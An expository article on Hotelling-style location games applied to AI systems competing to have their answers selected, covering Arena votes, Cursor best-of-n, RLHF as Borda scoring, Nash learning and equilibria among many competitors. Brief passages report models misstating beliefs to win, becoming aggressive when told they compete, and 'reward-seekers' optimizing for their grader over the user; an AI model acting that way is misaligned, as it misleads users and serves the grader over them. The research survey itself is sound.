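# Spatial competition models of AI systems that choose answers to be selected

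## How the competition for selection works

Spatial competition models are game-theory models in which each competitor takes a position and wins whoever is closer to it than to its rivals. Economists first used them to study where shops would open along a street, and political scientists later used them to study which platforms candidates choose. Computer scientists now also apply them to AI systems, because several systems often compete to answer the same question, and a person or a program keeps one of the answers.

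The code editor Cursor lets a programmer give the same task to several AI models and choose one result. According to Cursor's *Worktrees* documentation, the programmer types /best-of-n, the names of the models and a task, such as repairing a logout test that sometimes fails. Each model works on its own copy of the code. The programmer compares the results and picks a winner before any change goes into the main copy. Arena, a public website for comparing models, runs a similar contest between two models. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, users see two anonymous answers to their prompt, vote for the one they prefer, and then learn which models wrote them. Arena builds its public rankings from these votes.

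The answer the chooser likes best wins. Often that is also the answer the system has most reason to think correct, but it need not be. The answer that gives a system the best chance of winning also depends on what its competitors answer. Location games are a way to work out which answers competing systems will give as a result.

### Positions, targets and shares

Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, define the game in a very general form. Each competitor chooses a position, which may be an answer, a forecast or a style. There is also a set of targets, the things a position has to be close to. A distribution, written Q, gives each target its weight, and a measure of distance settles which competitor is closest to it. The closest competitor captures the target, and competitors at an equal distance split it equally. A competitor's payoff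 is the total weight it captures, here called its selection share:

sᵢ = Σ Q(y) · wᵢ(y), summed over all targets y

Here wᵢ(y) is 1/k if competitor i is one of k competitors tied for closest to target y, and 0 if another competitor is closer. For a continuous range of targets, an integral replaces the sum. Every target goes to some competitor, so the shares always sum to one, and whatever one competitor gains the others lose.

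Suppose users differ only in how long an answer they want, from 0 for a single line to 1 for a full essay, and are spread evenly over that range. Three models answer at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A user halfway between two neighboring models has no preference between them, so the borders lie at 0.35 and 0.70, and the models' shares are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Each model's stretch of the line is its Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to its position than to any competitor's. Anantharam and Baccelli (2020), in *Nash equilibrium structure of Cox process Hotelling games*, describe the same kind of division among three sellers and note that when rival sellers charge the same price, each seller's only aim is to make its cell as long as possible.

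The length of an interval measures its share of users only if users are spread evenly. If 40% wanted an answer at exactly 0.9 and the other 60% were spread evenly over the whole range, the same three positions would receive 21%, 21% and 58% of the users.

Spatial competition models assume that how much a person likes an answer depends on its distance from the one they would like best, an idea that comes from psychology. *PAL* (2024), a method for training models on the preferences of people who disagree, relies on the psychologist Clyde Coombs's "ideal point model", in which each person has one point they would like best and prefers whichever item is closer to it. There is good evidence that these points would differ from person to person. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a model of users' choices to 115,396 Arena votes,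 then simulated a service that knew each user's tastes and picked the best of ten models' answers to each prompt. The leading model supplied only 29% of the picks. Users differed in how much they liked tables and longer answers, among other things.

Accuracy fits the spatial model less well. It was the attribute users valued most, and Fradkin and colleagues assume that a less accurate answer is never better, other things equal. The targets are therefore all at the most accurate end of that dimension, and a competitor that falls short of them is probably unable to reach them. *Voronoi Choice Games* (Boppana, Hod and colleagues, 2016) studies a version closer to this situation, in which each player can choose only among a few points of its own.

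Real choosers can also reject both answers, as users did in 15% of the Arena votes, and such a vote adds to nobody's share. Another 17% were ties, which Fradkin and colleagues count as half a win for each side, as the game does. Real choices are also noisy. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) notes that people find it hard to choose between two options that are very close together, whereas in the game even a tiny difference decides the winner. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, where the competitors are companies deciding which model to offer, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) call this strict rule a standard simplification and discuss a softer one, under which a better match only raises the odds of winning. Any result that depends on competitors gaining a lot from tiny moves is therefore somewhat suspect.

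### Equilibrium

In the example above, the model at 0.9 has the smallest share, 0.30, and could increase it by moving. If it moved to 0.6, its border with the middle model would shift from 0.70 to 0.55, and its share would rise to 0.45. Even copying the middle model's answer would raise its share to 0.325, because the two models at 0.5 would evenly split everything from 0.35 to 1. Either move would reduce the middle model's share and give it a reason to move too. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor can gain by changing only its own, so 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 are not an equilibrium.

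A pure equilibrium, in which each competitor settles on one fixed position, may not exist, as Boppana and colleagues note. *On the Geographic Incentives of Multiple Concurrent Proposers* (2026), a paper on blockchain networks, includes a review of earlier results that gives three firms on Hotelling's line as the standard example of a game without one. If competitors in such a game took turns making their best reply, they would keep moving forever. Wei and colleagues call this a best-response cycle and show that companies choosing among AI models can fall into one.

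In a mixed equilibrium, each competitor draws its position at random, and no other choice would give it a larger share on average. This fits a language model better than a shop, because a shop cannot keep moving, while a model normally picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. If all n competitors draw their positions in the same way, each one's expected share is 1/n.

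### Many users, or one uncertain truth

So far the targets have been users, but the same formula covers a contest with a single unknown target. Suppose three forecasters guess what percentage of voters will approve a referendum, and the closest guess wins a prize. If every result from 0 to 100% is equally likely, guesses of 20%, 50% and 90% win with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Q now measures how probable a result is instead of how many users want something, and the selection share is a chance of winning instead of a fraction of users. A provider with a share of 0.30 therefore gets 30% of the users, while a forecaster with the same share gets either the whole prize or nothing.

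Frongillo and colleagues are particularly interested in contests over yes-or-no events, such as those on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Forecasters may state any probability between 0 and 1, but their forecasts are judged against the outcome, which is always 0 or 1. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.6, another puts it at 0.8, and the true chance is 0.7. The forecast of 0.8 is closer to the outcome whenever it rains, so it wins seven times in ten, even though both forecasts are equally far from the true chance.

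The two readings use the same mathematics but differ ethically. A system that shifts its forecast to win misstates something, whereas one that fits the length of its answers to its users' tastes does not, because there is no correct length. Many questions involve both taste and fact. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom prefers a certain tone, but there are also facts about the symptom. The user usually cannot check those facts when choosing between two answers, so the effective target is whatever the user believes is right.

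### A larger share or a majority

When several judges vote on the same answers, a competitor's goal may be to get as many votes as possible or only to get more votes than any other competitor. The best position can differ between these two goals.

In one example, three judges vote independently between two answers. A competitor can write a version of its answer that wins their votes with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0, or one that wins them with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The second version wins more votes on average (2 against 1.8), but the first is more likely to win a majority (probability 0.81 against 0.75).

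Political scientists have long known that maximizing votes and maximizing the chance of winning can lead a candidate to different positions. Aranson, Hinich and Ordeshook (1974), in *Election Goals and Strategies*, compared six goals a candidate might pursue and worked out conditions under which they are equivalent. Patty (2004), in *Generic Difference of Expected Vote Share and Probability of Victory Maximization*, proved that, with three or more voters whose votes are partly random, a position that maximizes expected vote share will almost never also maximize the probability of victory. This is because a candidate who wants votes values each one equally, while a candidate who wants to win weights each vote by the chance that it decides the election.

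*Plurality and Probability of Victory* (2000) shows that maximizing votes and maximizing the chance of winning are equivalent aims when two candidates with fixed positions face voters who cannot abstain and who all look alike to the candidates. The aims also coincide, trivially, when there is only one judge, such as a programmer who keeps one result in Cursor. The difference matters for panels and leaderboards, and is easy to overlook. Frongillo and colleagues list elections among the uses of their game and let the candidate with the most votes win, but they define each candidate's payoff as a share of the voters. Their theorems therefore describe candidates who want votes, and may not hold for candidates who want to win.

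### Who competes, and what it believes

In the textbook story the competitor is a shopkeeper, and nobody wonders who is doing the optimizing. With AI systems this takes some care.

The competitor is often a provider, a company that develops or offers a model. Providers get direct information about what wins. According to Arena's *How It Works*, Arena shares some of its users' feedback with developers and tests models before their release, so votes influence how new models turn out. A provider may also have goals besides being selected. In one of the games in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a user chooses the AI that offers her the highest expected utility, but the providers she didn't choose still gain or lose from what she does afterward.

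Raghavan's *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) is about producers, the people or firms that use an AI tool to make content and compete for an audience with that content. The tool itself does not compete in this setting, but its tendencies may limit the positions that its users can easily reach.

A training process can also do the optimizing, without anyone choosing a position. In one experiment in El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a model writes sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, an audience picks the pitch it prefers, and the researchers train the model further on the preferred pitches. This training pushes the model toward whatever the audience picks, even if nothing inside the model represents a contest.

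The model itself can also compete as it answers. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), researchers told models in a debate that they were competing, and the models became boastful, inflammatory and aggressive with no retraining. Without that prompt, they only boasted a little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a more settled disposition in "reward-seekers", models that optimize for what they believe their grader rewards, which may differ from what the user wants.

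A competitor has beliefs about the chooser, such as a reward-seeker's belief about its grader, and beliefs about the question. A report is truthful if it matches the competitor's beliefs about the question. In the mathematics of forecasting contests, that belief is the distribution Q, which all competitors know. For a provider, it is the company's best estimate of the right answer. For a producer, it is the person's opinion, even if the tool wrote something else. A training process has no beliefs, so the test can only be applied to the model it produces, by checking whether the model's answers conflict with the model's beliefs.

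*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable definition of a model's belief, though whether models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed. A model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing presses it to lie, as long as that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. The researchers ask about each fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no. If the replies conflict, they record that the model has no belief. A model lies when its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate when its belief is false, so it can be honest but wrong.

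This works for questions about verifiable facts, the only kind Ren and colleagues include. It is less reliable where belief comes in degrees. *BeliefScope* (2026) measures a model's stated probability, its choice and its action separately, and the three do not always change together. When Llama and Qwen models were given the same sampling settings, the differences between them shrank toward zero in probabilities and choices but changed direction in actions. Researchers who find that a model "misstates its belief" should therefore explain how they established the belief.

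### What the games predict

Location games support three predictions about how competitors behave. They may bunch together, as in the economist Harold Hotelling's original model, where two sellers on a street end up side by side. They may spread out, because in equilibrium many competitors distribute themselves over the targets roughly according to Q. Or they may misstate their beliefs. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster with no rivals gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, but a forecaster who must beat rivals can gain by reporting a different one.

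## The case that competitors move to the same answer

The prediction that competitors bunch together goes back to Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929). In his model, two sellers each choose a location and a price, but the argument is easier to follow without the prices.

### Two rivals on a line

In this example, users again differ only in how long an answer they want, spread evenly from 0 (brief) to 1 (thorough), but there are two providers, at 0.3 and 0.6. The users divide at the midpoint, 0.45, so the briefer provider wins 45% of them and its rival wins 55%.

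The briefer provider can do better by writing longer answers. Its share would be 55% at 0.5 and 59.5% at 0.59. It keeps everyone who wants something shorter, because those users have nothing closer to switch to, and it gains some of the users in the middle. Its rival has the same incentive to write shorter answers, since moving from 0.6 to 0.31 would raise its share from 55% to 69.5%. *Spatial competition with unit-demand functions* (Fournier, Van der Straeten and Weibull, 2020) makes the general argument that whenever two firms are at different positions, each gains customers by moving toward the other and loses none behind it, so no pair of different positions can be an equilibrium.

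Two providers that give the same answer can also have a reason to move. If both answered at 0.3, they would split the users equally, but one that moved to 0.31 would again win 69.5%. Neither can gain users by moving only when both are at the median, the point with half the users on each side. With both providers at 0.5, each has 50%, and one that moved to 0.4 or 0.6 would drop to 45%.

According to Fournier and colleagues, two firms end up at the median under any distribution of users, not just an even one, and however quickly dissatisfaction grows with distance, as long as every user picks one of the two. If half of all users want answers shorter than 0.2, both providers go to 0.2, however long the other half want their answers to be.

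This is bad for users. With both providers at 0.5, users are on average 0.25 from the nearest answer, and at most 0.5. With providers at 0.25 and 0.75, the average is 0.125 and the maximum is 0.25. Moving to the middle therefore doubles the average mismatch, and neither provider gains, since each has half the users in both cases. But the providers cannot stay at 0.25 and 0.75, because the one at 0.25 could move to 0.74 and take 74.5% of the users.

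Hotelling used distance to represent any quality on which products differ, such as the sweetness of cider, and complained that buyers everywhere face "an excessive sameness". He also applied the argument to the Republican and Democratic parties, arguing that their candidates avoid clear positions for fear of losing votes in the middle. *Location Games on Networks* (2016) notes that political scientists, including Anthony Downs in 1957, used location models without prices to explain why two parties adopt similar platforms.

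### A judge who compares two answers

The same reasoning applies to a preference judge, or a panel of them. Suppose five judges' favorite answer lengths are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, and each judge votes for whichever of two answers is closer to its favorite. An answer at 0.4, the median judge's favorite, beats every other answer. The median judge and the two who want less vote for it over anything longer, and the median judge and the two who want more vote for it over anything shorter. It beats an answer at 0.48, the average of the five favorites, by three votes to two. Economists call this the median voter theorem, and Fournier and colleagues credit it to Duncan Black's 1948 work.

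A model trained to win majority votes would therefore learn to give the median answer. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does something slightly different. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers, fit a reward model that gives every answer a single score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, named after an 18th-century voting rule:

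Borda(y) = average of P(y ≻ y′) over the answers y′ that y might face

Here P(y ≻ y′) is the fraction of people who prefer y to y′. The best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate, so an answer with a higher average win rate gets a higher score. Some developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. The median answer wins all of its votes, so it ranks first.

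Borda scores can pick a different winner than majority votes between pairs. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), three people rank blue first, then red, then green, while two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue wins a majority against either of the other colors. But red has the higher Borda score, winning seven individual comparisons to blue's six, because all five people prefer red to green. The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population, and it answered red almost every time. When they left green out of the comparisons, it answered blue.

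These rankings also fit on Hotelling's line if the green, red and blue answers have lengths 0.1, 0.5 and 1, two judges want a length of 0.5, and three want 1. The median judge wants 1, but a reward model trained on all three answers scores 0.5 highest. Standard training therefore still pushes every competitor toward one answer, but that answer depends on which others were in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues add that the Borda rule favors compromises that no group strongly objects to, and that its critics accuse it of rewarding bland answers over distinctive ones, a criticism close to Hotelling's complaint about cider.

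Bunching could also distort the training data. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues report that standard reward learning is sensitive to them. In the color example, red beats green five to nothing and blue beats green only three to two, so extra copies of green would help red more than blue. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, propose weighting each answer by the size of its Voronoi cell, so that a group of near-copies together gets roughly the weight of a single answer. To use this method, someone has to choose how to measure the distance between answers.

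### When no answer beats all the others

The median argument applies only when answers differ in a single respect. Suppose they differ in length and in how technical they are, and a provider is considering three: a short plain answer at (0, 0), a long plain one at (1, 0), and a medium-length technical one at (0.5, 1). Each of three judges again prefers the answer closest to their own favorite point.

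| Judge | Favorite (length, technicality) | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0.2, 0.1) | short plain | long plain | technical |
| Bob | (0.3, 0.7) | technical | short plain | long plain |
| Carla | (0.9, 0.5) | long plain | technical | short plain |

Of three judges, Ana and Bob prefer the short plain answer to the long plain one, Ana and Carla prefer the long plain answer to the technical one, and Bob and Carla prefer the technical answer to the short plain one. Each answer loses to another by two votes to one, so a competitor that settles on any of them can be beaten. The judges' names and ranking pattern come from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who use colors instead of answers.

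A rival can beat any answer in the plane, whereas no rival could beat the median on a single line. Three straight lines connect the judges' favorite points in pairs, and every answer lies off at least one of them. A rival that moves from an answer straight toward a line it is not on gets closer to the favorite points of both judges on that line and wins their two votes.

Each person in this example has consistent preferences. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) stress that combining such preferences can still produce a cycle. A reward model cannot represent the cycle because it gives each answer a single number, and if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues used standard training on comparisons with such a cycle, the model ended up naming one arbitrary color, green, every time.

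Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy, meaning a model's probabilities of giving each possible answer, that does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent:

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)]

This is a mixed equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player supplies an answer and tries to have the judge choose it. In training, the model plays against a blend of its current and original versions. For Ana, Bob and Carla, the solution is to give each of the three answers a third of the time. Against any single answer, this policy wins a majority in a third of the draws, ties in a third and loses in a third. Voting theorists had long known this solution as a maximal lottery, and *Is RLHF More Difficult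 than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that machine learning researchers had been studying it as the "von Neumann winner". In the color experiment with the cycle, a model trained with a method of this family named each color about 33% of the time. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to diffusion models, which generate images.

Randomized winners are also less sensitive to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues give an example in which a slight shift in the mix of judges makes a reward-trained model switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the Nash solution changes only a little.

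Still, this gives only limited protection against sameness. When one answer beats every other, a maximal lottery gives it all the probability, so on Hotelling's line Nash learning still chooses the median. When there is a cycle, two providers that both used Nash learning on the same judges would end up with models that have the same answer probabilities, although someone who asked both models the question from the example would get two different answers two times out of three.

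### What prices change

In Hotelling's model, sellers choose locations and then prices, and he believed that they would still crowd together. *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) found a mistake in his argument. When two sellers are close together, either can take the whole market by charging slightly less, so no pair of prices above cost is stable. If travel costs rise in proportion to distance and the sellers are equally far from the center, stable prices exist only when neither seller is between the quartiles, 0.25 and 0.75, or when both are at the same point and charge only their cost. Hotelling's argument therefore does not show that sellers would move to the center.

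D'Aspremont and colleagues let travel costs rise with the square of the distance to get a definite answer for every pair of locations. The sellers then move to opposite ends of the line. With a line of length 1, travel costs equal to the squared distance and no production costs, their formulas give a price equal to the distance between two symmetrically placed sellers. The price is 1 when the sellers are at the ends, 0.5 when each is a quarter of the way in from its end, and 0 when they meet. A seller that moves inward would win more customers if prices stayed the same, but its rival responds with a lower price, and the resulting loss is larger than the gain.

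Customers are on average 0.25 from the nearest seller when the sellers are at the two ends, the same as when both are at the center. In this model, price competition leads to too much variety instead of too little, and customers are no better matched.

de Palma, Thisse and colleagues (1985), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity*, rescued Hotelling's conclusion by making customers less predictable. If their tastes vary enough in ways that have nothing to do with location, any number of firms will locate at the center and still charge more than their costs. *Hotelling Games with Random Tolerance Intervals* (2019) describes a model of this kind, in which customers sometimes skip the closest seller for reasons of personal taste. A small price cut then attracts only some of the rival's customers instead of all of them, which makes it much less dangerous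 to stand next to a rival.

Irmen and Thisse's *Competition in Multi-Characteristics Spaces* shows that when products have several characteristics, firms that compete on price differ as much as possible in one of them, if it matters enough to buyers, and match each other in the rest. For AI providers, this might mean products that are nearly the same except for one clear difference, such as tone.

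### A common template

Competitors may also end up alike because their tools make some positions cheaper than others. *AI as a Centripetal Technology* (Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues, 2025) adds this idea to the 1979 model. Two producers use generative AI to make content, choose a style on a line from 0 to 1, and then set prices. A user's dislike of a style is t times its squared distance from the style they want. The mainstream style, called the template, is at 0.5, and a producer pays κ times the squared distance between its own style and the template. The model assumes that as AI improves, t falls, because users perceive smaller differences, and κ rises, because originality becomes harder relative to imitation.

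If the two producers stand a distance d apart, on either side of the template, each charges td more than its unit cost and earns

profit = td/2 − κd²/4 − F

where F is the fixed cost of access to AI. The first term grows with distance because distance softens price competition, and the second is the cost of originality. Profit is highest at d = t/κ. If t falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while κ rises from 1 to 1.5, the distance shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2 and the markup from 0.36 to 0.06. Users pay less, but each producer's profit before fixed costs falls from 0.09 to 0.015. Turegeldinova and colleagues conclude that beyond some level of AI capability, two producers can no longer both cover their fixed costs.

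The convergence follows almost directly from the assumptions about t and κ, so the model is better evidence of what a template would do than of whether one exists. Without the cost of originality, the producers move as far apart as they can, as in the 1979 model.

The formula d = t/κ also has a problem: it gives the best distance for two producers that always move together, but doesn't account for whether one would gain by moving alone. If each chooses its own position, the same demand and costs give d = 3t/(6κ + 2t), or 0.25 and then about 0.09 in the example. The producers end up closer together than the paper predicts because one that moves outward alone loses customers to its rival. Less perceived difference and a higher cost of originality still bring the two together.

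### Which premises fit chatbots

Many chatbots are free to use, and rival providers often charge similar prices for their paid plans, which removes much of the reason for providers to keep their answers different. *Horizontal Product Differentiation in Varian's Model of Sales* (2017) similarly finds that if firms in a cartel agree to keep prices high, both locate at the center. Chatbot users also have habits and loyalties unrelated to the content of the answers, which roughly matches the condition in de Palma and colleagues' model. The 1979 argument probably applies more strongly where companies buy large volumes of model output and compare prices closely.

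The assumption that every user picks one of the two answers is weaker. Hotelling saw that the pull toward the center would weaken if distant customers bought less, but he expected it to remain too strong for the public good. Suppose users are spread evenly but reject any answer more than 0.3 from what they want. Two providers at 0.5 then win 30% each, and the other 40% choose neither. A provider that moves to 0.7 raises its share to 40%. If its rival then moves to 0.3, each has half the users and neither gains by moving again.

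Fournier and colleagues found that, when users cluster symmetrically around one peak, both firms stay at the center only if users will accept an answer further away than the point where the density of users has fallen to half its peak. For a bell curve, that point is about 1.2 standard deviations from the center. A firm that moves outward gains users at the outer edge of its reach and loses some to its rival at the center, but the border between the two firms moves only half as far as the firm does. The move therefore gains users overall if they are more than half as dense at the edge as at the center. Arena's voters sometimes reject both answers, but this may be because they found the answers wrong, in which case a provider would not win them back by changing its style.

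People can also combine chatbots, which Hotelling's customers could not do with shops. If someone sends quick questions to one chatbot and long ones to another, the argument for bunching still holds, because each question goes to one provider and providers compete for questions instead of people. But if someone reads two answers to the same question, the second is worth little when it repeats the first. That gives providers a reason to differ, which the location game leaves out.

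Finally, providers adjust a model, see how users respond, and adjust it again, rather than calculating an equilibrium and moving straight to it. Hanaki, Tanimura and Vriend (2019), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation revisited*, studied players who behave like this, each making a somewhat noisy best reply to the others' current positions. These players spend almost all their time clustered near the center, even when there are more than two of them and sharing the median is no longer an equilibrium.

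## The case that competitors spread out to match demand

Two providers at the median have no reason to move until a third enters. Suppose users again want answer lengths spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a newcomer answers at 0.51 while the other two stay at 0.5. The newcomer wins everyone above 0.505, or 49.5% of users, and the other two get 25.25% each. If one of them moves to 0.49, it also wins 49.5%, which leaves 1% for the provider in the middle. That provider does best to jump past a neighbor, but then the neighbor is in the middle and has the same reason to move, so the three never settle.

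### Three to six competitors on a line

Eaton and Lipsey (1975), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered*, analyzed competition among any number of competitors. Avin, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Fault-Tolerant Hotelling Games*, restate their two conditions for an equilibrium on an evenly populated line. The competitor closest to each end must have a rival right beside it, because otherwise it could gain users by moving inward. Each competitor's total share must also be at least as large as the share any rival wins on one side of that rival's position, because otherwise the competitor could gain users by moving right beside the rival and taking that side.

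Three competitors cannot meet both conditions. The one in the middle would have to stand right beside both of the others, where it wins almost nobody. Larger numbers can meet them:

| Competitors | Equilibrium positions | Shares | Average distance from user to nearest answer | Lowest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 each | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | none | – | – | 0.083 |
| 4 | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4 | 1/4 each | 0.125 | 0.063 |
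| 5 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/2, 5/6, 5/6 | 1/3 for the middle one, 1/6 for the rest | 0.083 | 0.05 |
| 6 (one of many) | 1/8, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8, 7/8 | 1/4 for the middle two, 1/8 for the rest | 0.063 | 0.042 |

Four competitors therefore serve users only as well as two placed for the users' benefit, because two competitors give each answer. With five, the middle competitor gets a share of 1/3, twice as much as anyone else. A rival would gain nothing by copying its answer, because the two would split that share and the rival would still get 1/6. With six or more, there are infinitely many equilibria.

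These equilibria are not very stable. In the four-competitor case, one of the pair at 1/4 could move anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4 and still win exactly a quarter of the users, so it is indifferent between staying and moving. If it moves inward, the competitor still at 1/4 gains by following. This may partly explain why the noisy players that Hanaki and colleagues studied kept gathering near the center.

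Competitors that sometimes drop out are also a problem for this argument. Avin and colleagues proved that a game with three or more competitors has no pure equilibrium if each has some chance of dropping out. AI systems do sometimes drop out, for example when a model refuses a question or takes too long.

### Uneven demand

A more serious problem is that the positions in the table depend on perfectly even demand. Eaton and Lipsey warned in the 1972 draft of *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered* that results for an even distribution of customers do not carry over to any other distribution. In *General distribution of consumers in pure Hotelling games*, Fournier (2016) gives an example in which demand rises from one end of the line to the other, and three or more competitors have no pure equilibrium, however slight the rise.

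A competitor alone between two neighbors always covers half the distance between them, so it gains users by moving toward the denser side. No competitor can therefore stay alone, and three at the same point would not stay together, so all competitors must be in pairs. The members of a pair split the users on their left and right equally. If one side had more users, either member could move slightly toward that side and take all of its users, so the two sides must be equal. A competitor from another pair could do the same, so every side of every pair must hold the same number of users. But the border between two neighboring pairs is halfway between them, and with rising demand the upper half of that gap always holds more users than the lower half, so there can be only one pair.

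Osborne and Pitchik (1986), in *The Nature of Equilibrium in a Location Model*, report a more general rule from Eaton and Lipsey. When demand varies smoothly, a pure equilibrium can exist only if the number of competitors is at most twice the number of peaks in demand. If users' preferred answer lengths cluster around one value, at most two providers can reach such an equilibrium. With two clusters, the limit is four.

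Fournier also found that with enough competitors, there is always an arrangement in which none can raise its share by more than a small percentage, as long as demand changes gradually and is nowhere zero. For example, if demand rises by 10% from one end to the other, his formula shows that about 65 competitors are enough to limit any gain to a tenth of a competitor's existing share. This is probably the more relevant standard for AI providers, since real choices are noisy.

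### Choosing at random

Osborne and Pitchik instead let competitors choose their positions at random. With three competitors and uniform demand, there is a mixed equilibrium in which each draws its position uniformly from the middle half of the line. They found another in which one competitor always chooses the center and wins 39.6% of users on average. The other two draw positions mostly near 1/4 and 3/4, and win 30.2% each.

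A company launching a product doesn't have to choose its position at random for the choice to look random to its rivals. Osborne and Pitchik suggest that each firm might do its own imperfect market research, which its rivals have not seen, and choose the best position given what it found.

Their main result concerns large numbers. As the number of competitors grows, the distribution from which each draws its position approaches the distribution of users. The reason is easiest to see if c(x) is the density of users at a point x and f(x) is the density from which n competitors draw their positions. Neighbors near x are then about 1/(n·f(x)) apart, so a competitor there wins roughly

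share at x ≈ c(x) / (n · f(x))

If competitors did better in one place than another, others would move there. They do equally well everywhere only when the distribution of competitors, c, equals the distribution of users, f. A length that twice as many users want therefore attracts twice as many competitors.

Osborne and Pitchik acknowledge a gap in their proof. It assumes that demand is smooth and that the equilibria approach some smooth limit as competitors are added, then shows that this limit must be the distribution of users. They think these assumptions could probably be weakened. The result also does not show how many competitors are needed. Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed Equilibrium in a Pure Location Game*, studied games with four or more competitors and found that their equilibria tend to put too much weight on the edges of the range they use, so smaller groups do not match demand exactly.

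### A finite list of answers

Frongillo and colleagues specify how many competitors count as "many". They assume that only a finite number of answers are anyone's best option, so competitors choose among separate points rather than positions on a continuous line.

A user may want something that no competitor can produce. Each user still has a best available answer, the possible position closest to what they want, which Frongillo and colleagues call a pseudo-target. The demand for an answer x is the weight of everyone for whom x is the best available:

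P(x) = Σ Q(y), summed over all targets y whose best available answer is x

The smallest of these demands is p₀. Suppose users who ask how to fix a bicycle brake want a short list of steps, a full explanation or a diagram, with demands of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then p₀ is 0.2.

If the number of competitors n is greater than 1/p₀, competitors in every pure equilibrium give all the best available answers and no others. To see why, suppose nobody offered the diagram. Shares add up to one, so at least one competitor has a share of 1/n or less. It could switch to the diagram and win at least 0.2, which is more than 1/n when there are more than five competitors. So someone must offer the diagram, and the same argument applies to the other two answers. Once all three are on offer, a compromise between them wins no users, because each user has a closer answer. In Hotelling's result, by contrast, both competitors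 give the compromise.

That argument describes an equilibrium but does not prove that one exists. An equilibrium is guaranteed if n is at least 2/p₀, which is ten in this example. Frongillo and colleagues prove this by building the equilibrium. They first assign 2P(x)/p₀ competitors to each answer, rounded down, which here gives 5, 3 and 2. They then add any remaining competitors one at a time, each to the answer where it wins the most. Many parliaments distribute seats among parties the same way, using the D'Hondt method.

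When ten competitors split into groups of 5, 3 and 2, each has a share of 0.1. A competitor that switched answers would get 0.5/6 = 0.083, 0.3/4 = 0.075 or 0.2/3 = 0.067, so none switches. An eleventh competitor can choose among the same three shares, so it joins the largest group. A twelfth would get only 0.5/7 = 0.071 there, so it gives the full explanation instead. With twenty competitors, the groups are 10, 6 and 4. This equilibrium is also more stable than the ones on the line, because with ten competitors, any that switches loses at least a sixth of its share.

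Each answer needs at least two competitors because a competitor alone on an answer may be able to switch to another answer and keep its users. Suppose there are ten competitors, which is more than 1/p₀ but fewer than 2/p₀. Demand is 0.72 for the list, 0.16 for the explanation and 0.12 for the diagram, and users who want a diagram would take the explanation if no diagram were offered.

If eight competitors give the list, one gives the diagram and one gives the explanation, the one with the diagram has 0.12. It can get 0.14 by switching to the explanation and splitting both small groups of users with its rival. Nobody then offers the diagram, so one of the eight giving the list, who have 0.09 each, switches to it and gets 0.12. The two giving the explanation now have 0.08 each, and one of them can get 0.09 by joining the seven still giving the list, which returns the competitors to where they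 started. This example follows the pattern of a general counterexample by Frongillo and colleagues, which shows that no threshold lower than 2/p₀ would work for every game.

As n grows, the groups become more nearly proportional to demand. If k(x) is the number of competitors that give answer x, and c is any number below p₀/2, then in every pure equilibrium with at least 1/c competitors

⌊cn⌋ / (⌊cn⌋ + 1) ≤ k(x) / (n · P(x)) ≤ (⌊cn⌋ + 1) / ⌊cn⌋

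where ⌊cn⌋ is cn rounded down. The middle term is the size of a group divided by its proportional size. In the first bicycle example, it can be off by at most about 11% with 100 competitors and 1% with 1,000. The error therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Frongillo and colleagues say that earlier work on shops choosing from a finite list of sites had found the same limit, but not how quickly competitors approach it. Their theorems also cover forecasting contests, in which the best available answers are the possible outcomes.

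### Spread out and crowded at once

The ten competitors in the bicycle example spread out enough that two of them give even the least popular answer, and every user gets the best available answer. But they are also crowded, since they give only three different answers and five of the competitors give the same one. Two competitors picked at random agree 31% of the time.

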